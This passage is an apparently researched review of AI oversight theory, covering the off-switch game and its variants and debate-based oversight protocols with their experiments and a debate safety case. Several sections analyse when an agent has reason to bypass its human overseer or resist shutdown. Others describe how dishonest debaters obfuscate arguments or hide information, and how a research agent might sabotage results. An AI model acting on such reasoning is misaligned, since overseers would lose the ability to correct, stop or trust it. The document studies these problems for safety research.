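| The agent can learn her preferences only from her decision | It cannot bypass her and find out in another way |
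| The agent maximises expected value | The calculation predicts what the agent will do |

Some idealisations are easy to find because they are hypotheses of a theorem. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a similar agent is guaranteed to shut down when it should. These include the agent being able to control whether it shuts down, the human never requesting an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent knowing what the human has observed. Other idealisations, such as a single round and free questions, are easier to overlook because they are part of how the game works.

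### Changes that are harmless separately

Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She now allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so

value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

This exceeds the value of acting, 20p − 10, only when e is below 1 − p. In other words, the human must be wrong less often than the agent would be if it simply acted. (Deferring must also beat switching off, which requires e to be below p.)

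| Chance the action is good (p) | Human error rate (e) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0 | 9 | 9.5 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 9 | 7.5 | Act |

If the human in the first row can make mistakes, or if the agent is more confident, the agent still defers. If both changes occur together, it bypasses the human. Relaxing the assumptions one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the result is safe.

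Seven assumptions have 21 pairs and 127 combinations in all, so nobody is likely to test every one. The role listed for each assumption can help researchers choose which combinations to try first. Here, the human's mistakes make her advice less valuable, and the agent's confidence makes it need advice less. Both affect the same comparison, so researchers should vary them together.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in their original paper. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. For an agent whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, they showed that

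advantage of deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × C.

Here μ is the value the agent expects from the action, σ² measures its uncertainty about that value, and R measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with the action's value. C is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The subtracted term is the expected loss if the human overruled at random. The agent defers when its uncertainty and the human's good judgement outweigh this loss.

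The model also assumes that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who errs 20% of the time on actions worth ±10 errs only about 1.5% of the time on actions worth ±30. This assumption favours deference more than a fixed error rate would, and whether real overseers behave this way is an empirical question.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derived a more general formula that allows different error rates for good and bad actions. Suppose that p = 0.95 and the human wrongly stops 20% of good actions but never allows a bad one. Deferring then yields 7.6 and acting yields 9, so the agent still prefers to act. If the human instead allows 20% of bad actions but never stops a good one, deferring yields 9.4, so the agent defers. A confident agent therefore has more reason to bypass an overcautious overseer than a lax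 one.

The formula also allows unequal stakes. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, and the human makes each kind of mistake 20% of the time, then at p = 0.95 deferring yields 6.6 and acting yields 4.5. The agent still defers, provided it knows how bad the outcome could be.

Even a very small rate of user error can make an assistant do better by acting without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with equal probability. Booking immediately yields 40 on average, and asking a user whose answers are always right yields 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making the assistant confident enough that the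 booking is worthwhile.

Designers cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

Refusing to defer may not always be a fault. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable. If the agent really is right 95% of the time and the human only 80%, the human gets better results when the agent ignores her.

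However, this defence assumes that the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6 but the agent believes the probability is 0.95, and the human errs 20% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 on average and deferring is worth 4.

Neth considers this a serious problem for the approach. An uncertain agent was appealing because it would defer to people even if designers had not specified human preferences correctly. Once people can send misleading signals, the agent's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences, which are presumably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

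Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove the incentive entirely. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework for agents that learn what a human wants by interacting with her. In the example, a safe plan is worth 1. A risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that makes the agent believe the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

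An agent with this error is still uncertain, but both of the values it considers are greater than 1, so nothing the human tells it could make the safe plan look better. The error coincides with the bad case 5% of the time, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. The remaining cases can add at most 1.9, so on average the human loses, no matter what instructions she gives.

An off switch that relies on the agent's calculations doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to do better by ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe plan and shut down any agent that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the agent may avoid the situations where the switch works if it can, and then the loss returns.

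Carey also tried rewarding the agent for shutting down. With a large reward, even agents without the error shut down, and the human gets nothing. If the reward equals what the agent would expect to get by continuing, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the switch has a slight disadvantage or a slight advantage. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The agent would also need some incentive to keep the module.

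### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. But a capable AI may have read more files or inspected more of the environment than its overseer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that an agent with information the human lacks can have a reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

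In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has either legacy or modern code for the job, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0.

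If the agent always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A question then also signals to the human that the code is modern, which it could not do if the agent asked every time.

Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit, the best policy is for the agent always to ask, which yields a payoff of 1. When she sees the full number, the best policy yields 4/3, but the agent runs one of the two types of code without asking. They also found that letting the agent send more messages can make it defer less. If it can tell the human everything it has observed, however, it can always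 defer without loss.

In their analysis, bypassing the human gives the best average payoff. They say this could still be a concern because the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what people care about. They also say it is an open question whether examples like theirs are common in the real world.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a cost for asking. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the human operator cannot see. The retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the plan at

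0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49,

and would let it go ahead. Asking costs 100. The robot expects her to approve, so it has no reason to pay for the question, and the shelf collapses.

The robot and the operator have the same goal and both reason correctly from what they know, yet the off switch is useless. It would work if they had agreed that the robot asks only when it sees a hazard, because the question would then be a warning. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the operator having these preferences, but the agreement would still be worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. Tong shows that the robot and the operator can partly solve the problem over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from results and from the robot's questions.

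### Longer games and costly questions

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave relaxed three assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), and tried to repair the result each time. They first let the game last 100 rounds. If the agent proposes an action in the first round and the human tells it to shut down, the agent learns that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left in which another action might turn out to be good. So it stays on, does nothing for a round, and then proposes something else. Freedman and Gleave restored deference by adding a "wait" response, which lets the human reject an action without shutting the agent down.

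They then allowed the human to make mistakes, which are more likely in a long game because she has to judge long, complicated plans. They addressed this by having the agent ask about small steps that she can judge reliably. But this requires many more questions, so it depends on another idealisation, that asking carries no penalty. If there is a penalty, the agent will skip some questions. In the simple game, with p = 0.95 and a faultless human, it stops asking once the penalty for a question exceeds 0.5.

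A commenter on the post doubted that people can safely judge small steps at all, because a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what the bits would do. Freedman and Gleave found it somewhat reassuring that when their agents failed, they typically paused or asked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out an action that the human had just rejected.

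Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted the limitation that the agent can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside the agent's uncertainty being calibrated and the human's decisions being informative.

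*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies agents that act over many steps and can tamper with their own rewards. It proves that no single reward function can make such an agent meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every problem of this type. It proposes giving the agent separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety requirements.

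### The game as an account of incentives

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their game as an abstract stand-in for many more complicated situations, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and not as a realistic model of any AI system. They said that real cases might involve many people and machines, deception or physical coercion. They wanted to study an agent's incentives to let people switch it off, and they expected the core insight, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, to generalise.

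This is a defence of a minimalist idealisation, and much of the later work supports it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) gave the human a limited ability to tell options apart, and had the agent use a machine-learning model to infer her tastes from choices such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter. They again found that the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

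This link between uncertainty and deference may hold only in one family of models. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a multi-step game in which an agent chooses between acting and asking, with the off-switch game as a special case. The agent's learned rewards give it a reason to ask, so it does not need built-in uncertainty about human preferences. Uncertainty is therefore probably not the only source of deference.

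The guarantee that the agent will always defer has held up much less well than the account of incentives when assumptions are relaxed. It can fail when the human makes mistakes, the agent's beliefs are wrong, the agent knows something relevant that the human doesn't, the game continues, or asking questions has some downside. Neth sees a general dilemma for attempts to prove that AI will be beneficial. Interesting proofs need strong assumptions that may not apply to real AI agents, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that apply more widely.

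Nearly all of these variants still assume that the agent maximises expected value. Theorists can make the human less reliable by changing a number, but an agent that doesn't choose by comparing expected values needs a different model. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Training might produce behaviour that resembles it only in some situations. Some language models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, but we can't tell from this alone whether they did so for the same reasons as the agent in the game. To apply the off-switch result to a language model, researchers would need evidence that the model represents uncertainty about what people want, and that this uncertainty affects whether it lets them stop it.

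## A problem the idealisation hid: oversight by debate

Theorists found the weak points of the off-switch game by writing new versions of it, but the most serious weakness in oversight by debate appeared when people played the debate game. That weakness came from an assumption the researchers already knew was false but had expected to do little harm.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game for two agents. Both agents see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries only to win, and the judge may know far less than either agent.

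Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that two capable opponents chose to pursue, not every fact about every destination. Alice would answer Bob's last point if she could, so her silence is evidence that he is right.

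Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the questions get longer. They replaced the human with a polynomial-time judge, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI proposes solutions, this judge can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. If two agents debate optimally, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

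Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. She must say how many lie below 50 and how many lie above, and since her two figures must add up to 26, at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice must split that range in the same way. After about seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the roughly 10³⁰ numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take only about 100 rounds.

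Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know how many primes each half contains to point to the false one. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2⁵⁰ steps for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called such results "analogies only" and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. For real debates they relied on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they said was an empirical matter.

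"AI Safety via Debate" also reports one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that classified handwritten digits. Two agents argued for different digits by revealing pixels of the image. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This was encouraging for debates over evidence, but the task was too simple for either agent to make an argument too large for its opponent to follow.

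### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried the game with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the puzzle stood in for advanced AI systems. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by any means available. A judge who understood less physics had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer.

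The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because the theory predicts that honest debaters have a systematic advantage, and a small average improvement would not have confirmed that. Early free-text debates fell short of this target even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

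The researchers identified the faults and changed the rules to deal with them:

| Fault | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater evades questions | Each side lists its claims, and the next round covers a single disputed one |
| Every claim is true but together they mislead | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A phrase changes its meaning under challenge | Debaters can question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate |
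| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the topic of the next round costs a small part of the score |
| Overconfident claims usually win | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The third change, cross-examination, dealt with arguments that use a word in two senses. In one example, a debater claimed that when air escapes from inside an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased. The dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from before the attack. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient, so its answers either commit to one meaning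 or contradict each other. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team designed substitutes, such as putting the questions to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

In theory, cross-examination extended the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down. However, the proof still relied on the idealisation that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

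### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

One of the 2019 debates was about how far water would squirt from two pipes, and Beth Barnes argued both sides. She was sure that without friction the water would go equally far from both, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual-motion machine. She could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

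By December 2020 the team had learned that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose. Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument for it is large, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. As far as the team could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question it had been studying.

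A dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a related statement A that is as likely to be true as not, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is wrong. If A is false, the first step is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong because a true statement cannot imply a false one. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which step to attack. The dishonest debater can defend each step in the same way, which gives four steps with one error. After 20 rounds there are about a million steps and still only one error, so an opponent who attacks at random will almost certainly end up at a true step.

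Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody knew when they wrote, although a quick test shows it is not prime. A dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat a judge, who could learn that claims about factors are much harder to check than the result of the quick test. The obfuscated physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest arguments.

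The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, since honest debaters need them too. In two honest arguments that the team wrote out, less than half of the structure already contained around 30 statements, many of which could have ruined the conclusion on their own if wrong. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, and an honest critic would say the same of an obfuscated argument, so the judge cannot tell the two critics apart by this complaint.

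The assumption of unlimited computing power had hidden all this. A debater who can check every step of an argument, however long, will find any error in it. A limited debater may know that an argument contains an error without knowing where it is. Debate relied on debaters knowing where the error was, because Bob had to point to the false half every time, and the judge took a debater's failure to name a flaw as a sign that there was none.

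Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. The trials then showed that people could create it frequently, in ordinary language, on questions not designed for the purpose. Researchers had hoped that a real AI system's way of understanding a subject would guide it to the right part of a huge argument. Barnes and Christiano came to think this "overly optimistic", because an expert's reasons for believing something may have a very different structure from any argument a layperson could follow. They concluded that people can trust only arguments that are small enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough that they would be wrong only if they contained many errors.

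The evidence came from a fairly small project, and the researchers often took part in the debates themselves. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she wrote that the recipe might well not work for arbitrary claims. She also thought the honest debaters might have chosen poor tactics and might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The human trials therefore showed that limited debaters can get stuck, but not how often AI debaters would.

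### Protocols for limited debaters

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, which drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. The debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge, instead of zooming in on one part of an argument that exists only implicitly. An honest debater can then search the written argument for mistakes with a reasonable amount of computation. The judge may need to check only one step, but the debaters can no longer handle arguments too long to write down. A programmer, for instance, would have to explain how and why every piece of a large program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

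*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), by the same three researchers, restores the zooming but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim. Alice earns reward only if she gets the direction right, and she earns more the further off Bob's estimate was.

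Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 99 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1 in 99 chance of being false. Because Alice cannot identify the false one, she will probably choose a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only about one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. If she hides an error in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 in 9,801.

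This defence depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving explained that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model, because she could then navigate arguments that Bob can't. The theory avoids this problem by letting Bob consult Alice's own strategy while he forms his estimates. It measures the computation he needs by the number of times he consults her strategy, and the bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Bob doesn't need to consult Alice's strategy in simple cases like the one above, but the general guarantee is practical only when Alice divides her claims into a few subclaims per round.

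An assumption called stability replaces unlimited computing power. It means that small errors about the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, so an argument with a smaller ρ is more robust to such errors.

A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct is about as unstable as an argument can be. A dishonest Bob could say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He would then give each step a 99% chance of being correct, yet claim to be certain that the true conclusion was false. Alice could show that his estimate was wrong at any step, but only by one percentage point. This argument has ρ = 100, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a majority vote in which two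 thirds of the items are positive has ρ = 4.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice with or without one. By Christiano's original benchmark, instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since the overseer only misses some true answers that the AI knows. Barnes considered the formal work a big accomplishment, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for schemes like this. She pointed out that the new protocol does not solve the examples that she and Christiano had started with. It is still unknown how many important conclusions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use debate for fuzzier claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

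### When the evidence shares a mistake

The natural way to fix an unstable argument is to add evidence. One construction in the 2025 work supports each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* argues that the pieces may not be independent, and that checking them one at a time will not reveal the dependence.

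Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. With 11 independent pieces, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose all 11 rely on the same dataset and are all wrong whenever it is faulty, which happens 10% of the time. Each piece is as reliable as before, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time, and adding a thousand more pieces would not help. Even if the errors have a correlation of only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

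The objection comes from someone who does not work on debate and had not had a specialist check it, but the probability theory behind it is standard. It undermines a method of producing stable arguments from fragile ones, but not the definition of stability, which already allows errors to occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this method needs independence for safety as well as usefulness, and that the protocol does not check for it. A dishonest Alice who chooses the pieces of evidence can also choose what they have in common. The objector suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, but admits that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

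### Making fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. Bob doesn't need to know or estimate which subclaims are false.

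In their main example, Alice defends a claim that the judge will accept if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If she is lying about the majority, at most half of the papers really support the claim, so at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers must be ones that she has misdescribed. These are all among the two thirds that she counted as support. If Bob picks one of those at random, he finds a false one with probability at least

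(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Eleven such checks would catch her about 96% of the time, no matter how many papers there are.

Now suppose Alice says 50 of 99 papers support the claim. If she is wrong about even one of them, the majority disappears, and Bob would find the error with probability 1/50. He would have to check all 50 to be certain, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that relies on fuzzy judgements and would change if any one of them were wrong. But some true conclusions are like this, such as the result of an election won by 50 votes to 49, and no honest debater can make the margin larger.

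The saving is greater when the debate has several levels, because the truth of each paper may depend on further claims. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, a complete check would cover 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. In the two-thirds case, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of following the lie at each level, so a single debate exposes it with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. The chance that 64 debates expose it could be as low as about 63%, and it takes 191 to guarantee a 95% chance. That is about 1/5,000 of the number of claims in a complete check.

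If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses under these rules, so one loss is enough to expose a liar. But if the judge got 1% of the final claims wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 debates about 85% of the time. The overseer would then have to count losses to tell an honest Alice, who loses 1% of her debates, from a dishonest one, who may lose as few as 2.5%. This is possible, but it takes many more debates than it would with a perfect judge.

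The protocol strengthens the earlier guarantee in two ways. It ensures that honesty is rewarded on each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average over many questions. It also makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the older protocol Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. Any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρᵈ, where ρ measures the sensitivity at each of d levels. Some powerful methods in complexity theory avoid the black-box assumption by examining the code of the program that does the checking. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that these methods could be adapted to human judgement, for which nobody has the code,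 but they leave open some other way of relaxing the assumption.

### From an equilibrium to a trained model

All of these results concern equilibria, situations in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy. A theorem may establish that honesty wins at equilibrium without showing that training would reach it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues separately listed the hope that training would do so, encouraged by programs that had learned Go and chess by playing against themselves.

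The proof for prover-estimator debate makes the gap especially clear. To show that a good Bob exists and isn't too large, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure that improves his estimates step by step. They note that nobody could run it, because each step requires knowing the correct answers, so developers would have to find Bob by some other method. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

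The reward for honesty may also be hard for a learning algorithm to detect. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns an average of 1/4⁴, or about 0.004, on a scale from −1 to 1. A frequently dishonest Alice can expect to earn less, but the difference is less than 0.004, and random variation in a short training run could easily hide it.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the two roles with language models, using multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long from a reading test called QuALITY. Alice and Bob began as identical copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, and the researchers combined several of their verdicts by majority vote.

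Training lasted up to 100 rounds, with three debates for each question. Bob learned after every round from the squared difference between his probability and the judge's verdict. On this measure, always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Alice learned by reinforcement, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Her updates came after every fifth round, so she had at most 20.

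Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend, and his errors still varied widely. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour stayed almost the same as the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar trouble, and the larger one took four days to run 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 0.5 even though he could see the passage.

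Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't match what training produces, and they call the mismatch structural rather than a result of the models' size. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Alice hardly changed, so the experiment could not show how the incentives would change a prover that responds to them. They also list the small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely reasons for the failure, and they say the failure does not refute the framework. They did not test obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle.

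Guan and Hou also departed from the theory by training Bob directly on the judge's verdicts about the subclaims. In the protocol, his reward is the opposite of Alice's. An overseer of very capable AI would not have correct verdicts on all these subclaims, because supplying them is the problem that debate is meant to solve. Training on the verdicts should therefore have made Bob's task easier than it would be in real oversight, but he still didn't improve, which suggests that the models or the verdicts were the obstacle.

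A negative result has to transfer, just as a positive one does. The failure of these small models is weak evidence against the protocol if they would probably have failed even if it worked well for much more capable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would fail 95% of the time if the protocol worked and 99% of the time if it didn't. Someone who started out 50% confident that it works should drop only to about 49%. Finding the same pattern in a model trained to the point where it could write sensible subclaims would be much stronger evidence. Guan and Hou propose building up to this in stages, first making the verdicts reliable, then collecting coherent subclaims, then training Bob alone, and testing hidden flaws only once all of that works.

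Other debate experiments have had better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, among models that learn from AI feedback, training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Li and colleagues mention a similar method in the large-scale training of DeepSeekMath-V2, where one model criticises a mathematical proof and another criticises the criticism. A proof is a very sensitive argument, the kind that the newest debate protocol rejects. The likeliest reason the method still works is that the proofs are short enough for a capable critic to search, the condition that Barnes and Christiano had identified.

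Several groups have also found that debate helps language models judge answers on standard tests when the models have limited abilities or information. These experiments are poor evidence about obfuscation, because a debate method can beat a baseline by a few points on average and still fail against any debater who knows how to hide a flaw. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Barnes wanted fewer, deeper trials in which well-trained judges have to reach the right answer very reliably.

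### What must hold besides the theorem

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving wrote an outline of one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers would train this agent through debate. The argument that it is safe then rests on four claims:

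- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent does not become much less honest once it is in use.
- The place where it works can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly support the second claim. The first depends on training and could fail in ways that a proof about equilibria cannot rule out. For instance, training cannot reward an honest strategy that the agent never tries. Buhl and her co-authors therefore ask for guarantees that the agent explores enough of the possible strategies, as well as evidence that it scores well.

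Even the second claim needs more than a theorem, because the proofs assume the human answers each simple question correctly. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this bias. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. Systematic human error could make the result unsafe even if people patiently judged every branch of the argument, and in that case reaching the same verdict faster would not help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they choose.

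The third claim is about what happens after training. Prover-estimator debate's guarantee covers questions drawn from a fixed distribution, but a research agent will meet new kinds of question as its projects change. Buhl and her co-authors propose continuing the training while the agent is in use. This would keep the judges' verdicts relevant to the agent's current work, but it would require human judgement for as long as the agent operates.

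The fourth claim is necessary because even the ideal result allows mistakes. In the main equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate, the probability of a correct answer is above 1 − 5ε, where ε limits how often the assumptions may fail and how far the debaters may be from their best strategies. With guaranteed accuracy of 95%, the agent could still give almost 500 wrong answers to 10,000 questions. A company might accept that for experiments that other people will repeat. The same error rate would be much more dangerous if the agent could choose which answers to get wrong, because a saboteur needs only a few errors in the right places.

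## Comparing the causes at work in the toy and the target

Relaxing an idealisation shows how much a result depends on it, but not which version of the toy problem is closest to the target. That requires comparing the toy with the target itself. The number of features they share may be a poor guide to how much to trust the toy.

### Why counting resemblances fails

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Nobody had shown that these real similarities have much to do with life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) compares being the same colour as another swan with being the same length as another line. The two relations have the same logical structure, and swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be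 absurd to expect lines of one length to do so. A rule that added a little support for every resemblance would give some support to this conclusion.

In 1966 Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a more careful way to set out an analogy. The positive analogy consists of the features that two systems are known to share, and the negative analogy of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the first system that the second may or may not have. A prediction about the target always concerns something in the neutral analogy. For example, here is how someone might have compared the people in OpenAI's debate trials with future AI debaters in 2020:

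| Part of the analogy | Features |
|---|---|
| Positive | Both try to win, and both know more than the judge |
| Negative | Developers can copy an AI debater exactly, but nobody can copy a person |
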